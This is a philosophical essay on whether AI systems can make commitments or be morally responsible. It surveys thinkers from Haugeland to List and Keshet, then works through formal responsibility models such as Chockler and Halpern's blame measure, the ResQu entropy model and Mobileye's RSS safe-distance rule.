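In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), Haugeland used chess as his model. A player has to recognise the pieces and also notice when something happens that the rules forbid. If you find both of your opponent's bishops on white squares, although no pawn has been promoted, you can't just carry on. Either you are seeing the board wrongly, or someone has knocked a piece, or the two of you are no longer playing chess. A scientist whose instrument gives a reading that her theory rules out is in the same position. She checks the instrument, then her method, and if the reading persists she may have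 to abandon the theory on which she built her career. Haugeland called her refusal to ignore the conflict an existential commitment. Someone who would accept any result could not be right or wrong about anything.

A chess program that rejects an illegal position outwardly does what the player does, but it has no career to lose and would run just as well if a programmer deleted the legality check.

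Haugeland's critics have mostly asked what gives such a commitment its force. The philosopher Steven Crowell quotes Haugeland's answer, that its authority "comes from nowhere other than itself". He also quotes Joseph Rouse's objection that if I alone bind myself, I can release myself whenever I like, so the commitment only appears to have authority. Rouse compares it to Kierkegaard's king in a country where revolution is legitimate. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* makes the related complaint that Haugeland's unequal treatment of two skills, spotting violations and recognising the pieces, leaves him close to the view that truth depends on conventions.

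In practice, colleagues help hold scientists to their commitments by repeating experiments and asking why a bad reading went unreported. This suggests that commitment depends as much on other people as on what someone feels.

### Promising

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, one of the most admired early language programs, which moved coloured blocks around a simulated table. When a user typed an instruction to pick up a block, the program did so and replied "OK". Winograd later turned against this approach. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that people use language chiefly to make commitments. When one person makes a request, the other can decline, propose something else or accept, and accepting is a promise. The person who promised later reports that the job is done, and the requester declares whether they are satisfied. Either can back out along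 the way, but then owes the other an explanation.

Saying "I'll send it by Friday" therefore changes what other people may demand of you, whereas SHRDLU's "OK" did not change what anyone could demand of SHRDLU. Winograd and Flores concluded that a computer can convey the commitments of the people who program and use it, but cannot make a commitment itself.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies a similar idea to language models. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a practice in which people keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to claim. When a model tells a traveller that a ticket is refundable, only people can decide whether the statement was correct, and only people are accountable if it wasn't. Fenoglio holds that greater capability would not change this, because undertaking a commitment means occupying a position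 in which others can challenge you, penalise you and stop taking your word. Behavioural tests could not show that a system occupies such a position, just as testing someone's eloquence could not show that they are an ambassador.

That is a good account of why the airline has to answer for the refund. But on this account the machine lacks standing because of human institutions, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. People also grant these positions partly on the basis of ability. Toddlers, for example, can't sign contracts because they can't keep track of what they have agreed to. An agent that recorded its promises, carried them out and warned people when it was going to fail would have some of the abilities that lead people to trust one another's word, though it would still have nothing to lose by breaking its own.

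### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked in the same tradition as Haugeland, distinguished reckoning from judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is calculation, at which computers excel. Smith acknowledged that neural networks can cope with a world that does not divide neatly into separate objects, but he still counted what they do as reckoning. Judgement requires ethical commitment and holding one's own thoughts accountable to the things they are about. On this view, a machine has no grasp of the difference between the world and its own picture of the world.

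Imagine a car with a sensor that measures tyre grip. On the wet exit ramp the sensor reads 0.7, the value for a dry road, and the car starts to slide. A system that only reckons would calculate a limit of 67 km/h and carry on. A driver would take the slide as proof that the reading was wrong, because she is concerned with the road itself.

Ordinary cars can already do a little of this. Electronic stability control compares the direction the driver is steering with the rate at which the car is turning, and brakes individual wheels when the two don't match. Smith could reply that the system only compares two signals, without understanding that either has to do with a road. But drivers also reach the road only through their senses. A better reply is that a driver can doubt any of her perceptions, including the ones she uses to check the others, while stability control can check only for errors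 its engineers anticipated.

That difference is one of degree, and an agent that rereads a file after editing it, finds a mistake and looks for the cause already has a wider range than the car. The commitment Smith asked for is harder to reach gradually. A driver keeps checking because she doesn't want to crash, and adding more checks to a machine doesn't give it a reason to want anything.

### A life behind the words

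Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that machines also lack a biography. He imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will most likely live another ten years in poorer health. Adam asks a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists what to do, follows its suggestion and sleeps soundly.

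Sparrow finds this shallow, although he sees nothing shallow about using an app to calculate compound interest or trusting a garage to diagnose a noisy engine. Anyone could do those jobs for us. But the decision about Adam's father is Adam's own, and any remorse he feels will be about his decision, not the app's. This seems right, but it would be equally true if Adam had asked a priest, so the point isn't specific to machines.

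The part that does concern machines comes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who held that a moral remark has weight partly because of the life of the person who makes it, and that only some people "stand behind" their words. A woman who once had to make this decision about her own father might tell Adam something important in a sentence that would be banal on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, and Sparrow adds that we cannot make sense of a machine whose life was blighted by guilt or transformed by forgiveness, so we cannot make sense of its remorse either.

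The woman's history matters to Adam for two reasons. First, it is evidence that she knows what such a decision is like. A machine could partly make up for lacking this knowledge, because a language model's training text includes many accounts by people who have faced the same choice, and the model could pass on what they learned, as a good book might. Second, the woman has lived with her decision and will have to face Adam if her advice turns out badly, and passing on other people's experience doesn't put a machine in that position.

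Sparrow is less convincing when he says that only creatures with expressive bodies and faces could show us remorse. People with paralysed faces can feel remorse and express it in a letter. He could answer that we know such people through the lives they share with us, since he also counts shared lives as relevant. But then a machine that had worked beside people for years, and remembered what it had done to them, would have part of what he requires. Sparrow says that if a machine established itself among us to that extent, it might be unclear whether it was still a machine, which comes close to making his conclusion true by definition.

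### Giving machines something to lose

The essay in Epoché Magazine accepts Haugeland's diagnosis but proposes a remedy. It argues that human beings came to care about things through evolution, without anyone designing them to. Developers already keep and copy the software that works best, much as pigeon fanciers breed from their best birds. They could select for systems that recognise that things run out and people die, and that connect future possibilities to their own history. The essay offers driverless cars as an early success because they brake for obstacles that nobody listed in advance, but it concedes that their apparent responsibility may be an illusion.

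It also objects that chatbots have no past. A model released in 2020 could process only about 3,000 words of a conversation at a time, and GPT-4 could process about 24,000 in 2023. Later models can process far more, and many products save notes between conversations. But a system can store information without caring about it, just as a car's computer can store the fact that fuel runs out without caring whether it does.

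Selection has a similar limitation. Developers can select only for what they can observe, and a car that brakes out of something like concern will pass the same tests as one that brakes without it. This objection isn't decisive, because natural selection also acts only through what animals do, and it produced animals that care. But an animal that ignores a limit can die, and caring may have been an efficient way to avoid that. When developers discard a poor model, they lose money, but nothing in the process requires the model itself to have anything to lose.

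The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed changing this in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019) by building robots from soft, vulnerable materials full of sensors. Such a robot would have to look after itself, as a living body does through homeostasis, the process that keeps its temperature, energy and so on within the range it needs to survive. The robot's sense of its own condition might then develop into something like feelings, which would give meaning to what it did.

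A simple version of the idea might measure the robot's need as

need = (*b* − *b*\*)² + (*t* − *t*\*)²

where *b* is its battery charge, *t* is its temperature, and *b*\* and *t*\* are the best values for each. The robot would choose the actions that it expected to reduce this number. Engineers could run the same formula in a simulation where nothing can break, and there it would produce only behaviour that resembles having stakes. A physical body adds real consequences, because a robot that lets its temperature climb too far will stop working, whatever its software contains.

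However, an event can have consequences for something without mattering to it. A candle that burns down will go out, but it doesn't care whether it does. Man and Damasio hypothesised that the right kind of vulnerable body would make such consequences matter to a machine. This is reasonable, since the same thing presumably happened in animals, but they were describing a research programme and had no such machine to test.

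Even if this approach worked, the robot would care first about itself. A surgical robot with a body to protect might stop halfway through an operation to save its battery. Man and Damasio proposed adding empathy, so that the robot would feel worse when people around it did, but its capacity for responsibility would then depend mostly on that empathy. Haugeland read "death" in Heidegger as the collapse of the way of life through which a person makes sense of things, which is not quite a matter of survival. A scientist in perfect health faces this collapse when she gives up her theory, but a robot afraid of overheating does not.

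### Companies

Companies seem to be responsible without feeling anything. If a firm dumps waste in a river, people blame it, boycott it and demand that it pay, though nobody supposes the firm has experiences. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, cites this practice to argue against philosophers who think only conscious beings can be responsible. He also notes that consciousness isn't enough, since young children and people with dementia are conscious and we generally excuse them. Sparrow had argued that machines can't be responsible because they can't suffer punishment. Courtenage replies that we punish companies, which can't suffer either.

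An AI system can have parts that do the same jobs as a company's objectives, its records of how things stand, and the committees that rank its options. Its designers can also give it a definition of harm, much as a company writes one into its policies. If this arrangement is enough for a company, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be enough for a machine.

Courtenage nevertheless thinks that machines fail the test of control. He draws on the philosopher Robert Kane's idea of hidden manipulation. Suppose someone secretly alters your beliefs and desires until you want to hurt your neighbour. If you then do so, you aren't responsible, even though you are doing what you want and nobody is forcing you, because the desire is not your own. Courtenage argues that designers do the same to every machine. Adding randomness doesn't change this, because the designers chose to add it, and neither does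 letting the machine rewrite its own code, because the original design determines how it does so. A company passes the test because its members have wills that its founders did not design, so directors who have come to care about rivers, for example, can change its policy.

Parents and schools also shape what people want, so the argument needs to explain why upbringing doesn't excuse everyone. The most plausible difference is that Kane's manipulator aims at a particular choice and rules out any other, while an upbringing leaves more choices open. Courtenage allows that a machine with a general enough design might be free enough to be responsible, though he doesn't know where the threshold would be. Language models are hard to place on this scale. Their training text comes from millions of people with no common plan, so their design seems to leave a lot open. But developers then train them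 to have certain values and a certain character, with more control than any parent has.

His explanation of why companies qualify also weakens them as an example. If a company is responsible because of its members, it is not a case of responsibility without feelings, since its members have feelings. A trading company's staff might all leave while its software goes on buying, selling and paying the bills. If the software then ordered a cheaper chemical that poisoned a river, a court could fine the company, and the software might stop using the chemical because the fine made it expensive. But nobody would be ashamed, and anyone who wanted an apology would have to find the owner. Unlike an ordinary company, it would have no people's jobs, savings or reputations at stake, only a bank balance that would trouble nobody if it fell to zero. The company could perhaps be liable, but resenting it would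 make little sense.

### Control, knowledge and reasons in an AI agent

The three usual conditions for moral responsibility (control, knowledge and free choice) don't include caring. Many philosophers believe a person can be free even if everything they do has prior causes, and they explain freedom as the ability to respond to reasons.

Suppose a hospital gives a language model agent access to its patient database and tells it to remove duplicate records. Two records belong to different people who have the same name and date of birth but different addresses, and the agent deletes one of the records.

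*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) gives a useful test of control. A state of mind makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in slightly different circumstances. The hospital's engineers could check whether the agent leaves both records alone when it classes them as belonging to two people, and whether it still deletes one when it classes them as duplicates but the instruction is worded differently. If rewording alone changes what the agent does, the classification wasn't controlling the action.

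*Knowledge.* Courtenage's version of this condition requires an agent to understand what harm is and to be aware that its particular act will cause some. A language model asked whether losing a patient's record is dangerous will readily mention allergies and drug doses, but it may not use that knowledge when it acts. An agent that can describe the danger but deletes the record without checking the addresses lacks the required awareness of what its own act will do.

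*Response to reasons.* John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the standard account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The process that led to the action must let the agent recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand, and act on them. The engineers could test this by adding a note that one record is evidence in a lawsuit, then a note that the patient is in intensive care. An agent that stopped for the lawsuit but not for the patient would be responding to reasons, but not in a pattern that makes much sense.

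A well-built agent might do fairly well on all of these tests. But Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the person's own. It becomes their own when they see themselves as the source of what they do and accept that others may fairly blame them for it. This requirement brings back something close to caring, in an account that otherwise does without it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers' conflicting views on how much of this a machine needs to be a moral agent. Daniel Dennett thought a computer could be responsible if it had beliefs about its own beliefs and desires, like HAL in the film *2001*. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders required less, counting a system as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts independently and adapts. But they separated agency from responsibility. A search-and-rescue dog can do good or harm, and we correct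 it when it misbehaves, but we don't hold it responsible as we would a person. Carissa Véliz objects that algorithms are "moral zombies", because without sentience they lack moral understanding. Joanna Bryson thinks people may well be able to build machines with the necessary capacities, but sees no good reason to do it.

The comparison with the dog suits the hospital's agent quite well. Engineers can correct, restrict or replace the agent without anyone deciding whether it deserved blame.

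### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't meet even the conditions for responsibility that don't require caring. In his view, a responsible agent must take on commitments, which requires that its thoughts mean something to it and that it regard its actions as its own. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is just faulty, because only the people who read it give the number a meaning. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect.

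His title refers to how these models produce text. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next piece of text, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of option *i*, and *T*, the "temperature", controls how much the scores matter. The system then picks an option at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the hospital's agent has only two options, "delete" with a score of 2 and "ask" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it deletes the record about 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it does so about 88 per cent of the time, and close to zero it almost always does.

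Keshet is right that the random draw isn't a choice. Lowering the temperature removes nearly all the randomness, and nobody would think this made the agent more responsible. But the draw is only the last step. Suppose a note about intensive care changes the scores to 1 for "delete" and 6 for "ask". At a temperature of 1, the chance of deletion falls below 1 per cent. If the agent responds to reasons, it does so when it computes the scores, and the randomness of the draw isn't evidence for or against that.

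Keshet claims more broadly that the whole process is statistical. Models learn to predict the next piece of text in human writing, and he notes that they do no sampling while they learn. That is true of the first stage of training. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples complete answers or attempts whole tasks, and a scoring procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. Training therefore rewards more than predicting human text, though this doesn't give a model commitments.

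List argues that a mechanical description of a system doesn't show that it lacks choice. A description of someone's neurons wouldn't mention votes or promises, but we need to mention them to explain why people go to polling stations. He proposes three conditions for free will: the system pursues goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, it has alternatives, and its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on how we can best explain its behaviour. Thermostats and basic chess computers don't meet them, because a mechanical explanation of what they do is simpler and just as good.

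Explaining an advanced AI system's behaviour without mentioning goals may be practically impossible. List also cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found parts of language models that reliably encode the locations and dates of things mentioned in a text. This is some evidence that the models have an internal picture of the world, but it is limited because a map also encodes locations.

List argues that even a deterministic program can have alternatives, because possibility depends on the level of description. Given the exact state of every circuit, only one thing can happen next. But "an agent comparing two similar records" is a coarser description that fits a huge number of exact states. Some of these lead to deletion and others to a question, so at that level both are possible. A roulette wheel also has alternatives in this sense but has no free will, so the argument depends mostly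 on the goals and beliefs.

Keshet and List disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Keshet treats ownership and commitment as part of free will, while List does not, which is why he can say that great apes probably have free will without being morally responsible. He thinks responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought. He does not claim to settle whether any current system has free will. One could consistently say that the hospital's agent chose to delete the record, in List's sense, and that it isn't to blame, for Keshet's reasons.

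They do disagree about whether anything could mean something to such a system. Keshet points out that a model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. This fault is serious but could be corrected. If a system held to what it had said, admitted contradictions and changed its behaviour to remove them, Keshet would presumably still call it a simulation. If so, his argument rests on the comparison with the thermometer rather than on the inconsistency, and that comparison is weak because a thermometer can't reconsider a reading.

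### The responsibility gap

If the agent isn't to blame for the deleted record, perhaps somebody else is. The developers wrote no rule about matching names and could not have predicted this particular mistake. The hospital bought a product that had passed its tests, and the clerk who typed the instruction could not have foreseen the result.

Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they control it and can predict what it will do. When a machine learns from experience, its makers gradually lose control of it and the ability to predict its behavior. Eventually nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not fill.

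The hospital can't be excused so easily. A drunk driver who may have been unable to control the car at the moment of the crash could still have decided not to drink. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven use this example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, to argue that people should design systems so that outcomes can be traced to someone who understood enough to answer for them. If the hospital let an agent permanently delete records without a backup, somebody made an ordinary bad decision. Most supposed gaps in responsibility can probably be closed by tracing the outcome to an earlier decision like this.

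The case is harder if everybody took care. Suppose the hospital tested the agent on thousands of old records, kept backups and had a clerk check a sample of the deletions. A patient comes in during the few hours before anyone notices the error, and a doctor prescribes a drug she is allergic to. Harm without blame is common enough in surgery, but here we would have called a clerk careless for deleting the record without looking at the addresses. Because the agent did this instead, there may be nobody to call careless.

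Daniel Tigard replied to Matthias in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. Blame is only part of it. The patient can demand an explanation and compensation from the hospital, and the hospital can correct the agent and change its procedures. These familiar responses don't depend on finding a culprit.

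This deals with most of what people need after an accident. It leaves something out only if the patient is also owed someone to blame. She may just want someone to be sorry, which doesn't require anyone to have been at fault. The hospital's director could visit her, admit what happened and take charge of putting it right. The director would then be taking responsibility in the full sense, despite having done nothing wrong.

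Sparrow is stricter. He holds that if designers or users put a machine into situations whose ethical questions they can't anticipate, they become responsible for whatever it does. This is a lot to ask of the clerk, who only typed an instruction. It is fairer to the people who chose to have an agent handle medical records, because they could have decided against it, as Sparrow thinks they should when the stakes are high enough.

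## Formal models of responsibility

When a hospital's AI agent deletes the wrong patient's record, it isn't obvious how to divide responsibility. Computer scientists and engineers have tried to make questions like this precise enough to calculate. Their models serve different purposes, from dividing blame after an accident to stopping a driverless car from causing one. The models also test the Dreyfus brothers' view, because each is an attempt to write down part of what, in their view, a responsible person grasps without rules.

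### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The obvious test for causation, whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause, fails when there are more causes than necessary. Suppose a committee of eleven elects its chair unanimously. If any one member had voted the other way, the candidate would still have won, so the test implies that nobody's vote caused the victory.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl worked out a more permissive definition. A vote is a cause if the result would have depended on it in some variation of what happened, such as one in which five other members had switched sides. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), turned this into a measure of how far the real situation was from the nearest such variation:

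degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. After an 11–0 vote, *k* is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. After a 6–5 vote, *k* is 0 for everyone in the majority, so each of them has a degree of 1, while the five who lost have 0 because their votes did not cause the result. The six winners' scores add up to 6, so these are not shares of a fixed total.

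A vote has obvious variables and an obvious rule for combining them. In other cases somebody has to draw up a causal model, which lists the variables and gives an equation for how each depends on the others. In Chockler and Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first. A simple model has three variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, and whether the bottle breaks, which it does if either of them throws. The children have identical roles in this model, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. This seems wrong, since Billy's rock never touched the bottle.

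A better model adds a variable for whether each rock hits, and an equation under which Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit. Billy's degree is now 0. Suzy's depends on which variations the modeller allows. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle would have survived without her throw, so her degree is 1. But this means imagining that Billy, who never misses, throws at an intact bottle and misses. Chockler and Halpern let the modeller exclude such unreasonable variations. In the nearest remaining variation, Billy doesn't throw, which gives Suzy a degree of 1/2.

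The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. Blame depends on what the person believed before acting, and Chockler and Halpern define it as the responsibility the person should have expected to have:

blame = Σ *p*(*s*) · *r*(*s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the person gave to situation *s*, and *r*(*s*) is the degree of responsibility that the act would have in that situation. Imagine a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One has live bullets, the others have blanks, and none of them knows who has which. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thought it equally likely to be any of them, they all have a degree of blame of 1/10.

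The degree of blame depends heavily on which beliefs the formula uses. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If she had no idea that the drug could do this, her blame is 0 relative to what she believed. A lawyer might argue that the danger is well documented and that she should have taken the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what she would then have known, her blame is high. The formula can be applied to either set of beliefs, so it can't settle which one the court should use. If we always used people's actual beliefs, anyone could avoid blame by deliberately staying ignorant.

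Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives open to a person, though they accepted that moral judgements need both. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner later added alternatives in a measure of blameworthiness (2018). Roughly, the score is based on how much the chosen act raised the probability of harm compared with something else the person could have done, and it is lower if that alternative would have been burdensome. Measuring someone's blood pressure takes little effort, so the doctor's score would fall only slightly, provided that she had some reason to think the drug might be dangerous.

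*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, describes an experiment in which the psychologists Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado compared the 1/(*k* + 1) measure with people's judgements. Members of a group played a game that involved counting triangles, and participants judged how responsible each member was for the group's result. The measure predicted these judgements better than either the simple test of whether the result would have changed without that person or a score based on how far each player's count was from the true number. In later work with Ro'i Zultan (2013), they found that judgements also depended on how important a player's contribution had seemed before anyone acted, which the formula leaves out.

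These results are good evidence about how people judge games with a few players and clear rules, where the experimenter has in effect supplied the causal model. Courts don't always divide responsibility this way. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But Chockler and Halpern point out that under a standard principle of American tort law, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink when somebody else also caused the damage. If Billy has no money, the bottle's owner may be able to recover the full price from Suzy.

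The measure also gives odd results when an accident happens only if several safeguards fail. Suppose the hospital loses the record only because the agent deleted it, the clerk didn't happen to check it and nobody had kept a backup. Changing any one of these would have saved the record, so all three have a degree of 1. This is useful to an engineer trying to prevent the next loss, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to find weak points in a system. But it is too crude for assigning blame, because it gives the same degree to a clerk who checked as many records as she was supposed to and a manager who decided against backups.

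*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal or typical. If the hospital normally keeps backups, and clerks normally check one deletion in twenty, the missing backup can count as a cause while the clerk's failure to check this particular record does not. This verdict is more sensible, but reaching it also requires deciding what is normal in a hospital.

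### The human share of a joint decision

The 1/(*k* + 1) measure applies to a known set of actions with a known outcome. Someone designing an alarm or a diagnostic aid wants to know in advance how much the person using it will contribute on average. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure for this purpose. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

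*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and *p* is the probability of each. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. For a person who gets a recommendation from a machine and then decides what to do, the measure comes to

human share = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

where *X* is what the person does, *Y* is what the machine recommends, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the person's action that remains once we know the recommendation.

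For example, a factory machine flags half of all parts as faulty, and an inspector rejects 90 per cent of the flagged parts and 10 per cent of the rest. Overall she rejects half the parts, so the uncertainty in her decision, *H*(*X*), is 1 bit. Knowing whether the machine flagged a part lets us predict her decision with 90 per cent confidence, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Her share of the responsibility is therefore about 47 per cent. It would be 0 if she always followed the machine and 100 per cent if her decisions were independent of its flags.

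The number measures how independent an inspector's decisions are of the machine, not how careful the inspector is. An inspector who ignored both the parts and the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 per cent. One who examined every part carefully and agreed with the machine each time would have a share of 0, as would one who always did the opposite of what it recommended. Douer and Meyer say that they mean only causal responsibility. They treat some causal responsibility as necessary for meaningful human control, but do not claim that it is sufficient.

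Their main example was a weapon that detects and classifies targets but leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed that the operator is perfectly rational and knows exactly how accurate the machine is. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other things, the operator's share of responsibility drops below 20 per cent. This figure is the same whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only cancel it, although the model leaves out time pressure, which might matter a lot. The operator's share rises if her priorities differ from the designers'. For example, an operator who is much more worried than the designers were about hitting civilians should rely less on the machine's classifications, even if they are more accurate than her own.

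Douer and Meyer tested these predictions in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), with 60 students at Tel Aviv University acting as quality inspectors. In each trial, the students saw a rectangle representing a product. Defective products tended to be taller, but their heights overlapped with those of good products. A red or green square showed an automatic aid's conclusion. Students won a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good product, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

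The researchers set the task's difficulty by varying *sensitivity*, the distance between the average heights of good and defective products, measured in standard deviations. Half the students had a sensitivity of 1, which makes mistakes common, and the others had 2.3. Every student worked with both a poor aid (sensitivity 1) and a good one (sensitivity 2.3). They did 100 trials with each aid, and only the last 50 counted.

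In a second experiment, 30 more students, all with a sensitivity of 1, used two good aids. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other was set so strongly to avoid missing defects that it flagged 80 per cent of the products, and only about half of those were defective.

| Student's sensitivity | Automatic aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | 69% | 77% |
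| 1 | Good | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | Good | 47% | 60% |
| 1 (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% |
| 1 (second experiment) | Good but overcautious | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured shares rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98, but the measured share went up by only about six points for every ten-point rise in the prediction. The model was wrong by more than 30 points in both cases where students who were bad at the task had a good aid with the same priorities as theirs.

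Those students overestimated their own ability. In the first experiment, the students and the good aid together achieved an equivalent sensitivity of 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3. The students would have done better to follow the coloured square without looking at the rectangle. By the model's measure, they took on more responsibility than they should have.

A workplace case shows how much a model's results depend on the options that the modeller includes. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied an Israeli dairy with 30 milk containers. When a container runs out, a sensor sends an alert and the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor wrongly reports that a container is empty, and flushing it wastes 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can first leave the control room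 and climb a ladder to look inside, but this takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was correct.

Only about one in 4,000 alerts is false. Even when the operator suspects that an alert is false, it is 99.8 per cent likely to be correct. In that case, flushing the container has an expected loss of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for going to look, so the best policy is always to obey the alert. An operator who does so adds no uncertainty of his own, so his share of the responsibility is 0.

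The researchers then asked five employees about an imagined operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The real control-room operator thought the imagined operator had acted more or less correctly. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance director held him fully responsible, and a worker on the production line largely agreed. They said he should have consulted the supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier. Douer and colleagues compared this to the well-known tendency to blame people for things that their circumstances explain, though they acknowledged that five answers are only anecdotal.

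The colleagues had a point, however, because the model let the operator flush the container or go and look, but not make a phone call. By the researchers' own figures, an operator who doubted an alert should be willing to call if that would settle the matter for less than about 11 shekels. If the model had included the call, the best policy would have depended on the operator's own doubts, and his share of responsibility would have been more than 0.

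### A driver's duty of care

The best-known attempt to make a machine behave responsibly by definition comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) begins with the difficulty of proving a car safe by testing. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that a driverless car was a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of testing, and any change to its software would mean starting again. The makers also couldn't promise that the car would never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by motorway traffic can't stop other cars from hitting it.

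They aimed instead for a car that never *causes* an accident. The law of negligence requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and the Mobileye researchers turned one interpretation of this duty into mathematics. They called the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It formalises five rules of common sense:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
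- Give way even to people who should have given way to you.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

The first rule requires a safe distance from the car in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at speed *v*, and the front car brakes as hard as we can reasonably expect, at a rate *B*. The car behind takes a time *ρ* to respond. In the worst case it accelerates at a rate *a* during that time, so it covers *vρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *aρ*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*.

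A car that brakes steadily from speed *u* at a rate *b* stops after *u*²/2*b*. The front car therefore stops after *v*²/2*B*, and the car behind needs (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* once it has begun to brake. The front car brakes harder, so once the car behind is the faster of the two it stays faster, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. To avoid a collision, the initial gap must be at least the difference between the two stopping distances:

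*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*²/2*B*

Take two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a response time of one second, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking by the car behind of at least 4 m/s², and braking by the car in front of at most 8 m/s². Then

*d* = 25 + 1 + 91.1 − 39.1 ≈ 78 metres

The answer changes considerably with the assumptions about braking:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
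|---|---|
| As above | 78 m |
| Car behind brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 48 m |
| Car behind may manage only 3 m/s² | 108 m |
| Car in front may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 86 m |
| Car in front could stop instantly | 117 m |

At this speed, the advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front gives a gap of 50 metres. This is close to the distance the formula gives for a car with good brakes, but much less than the distance it gives for one with poor brakes.

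RSS also specifies what the car behind must do when the gap becomes too small, for instance because another car has slowed down. It may not accelerate at more than *a* during the response time. After that it must brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again until the gap is safe. The researchers prove that a car that always does this will never run into the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than *B* or drive backwards. In the proof, the car starts at a safe distance, the required response gets it through each dangerous period without a collision, and each period ends with the car either at a safe distance or stationary.

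This also gives a rule for assigning responsibility. If both cars respond properly, they cannot collide, so if they do collide, whichever failed to respond properly is responsible. Under this rule, the driver behind is not always responsible. For example, if a car slows down on a hill and rolls back into the one following it, RSS is meant to assign responsibility to the car that rolled.

### What the modeller has to supply

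These models all leave important judgements to their users. Someone decided that Billy's rock needed its own variable and that the dairy operator's phone call did not. The Dreyfus brothers would say that the skill is in choosing the variables, and that anyone can do the arithmetic.

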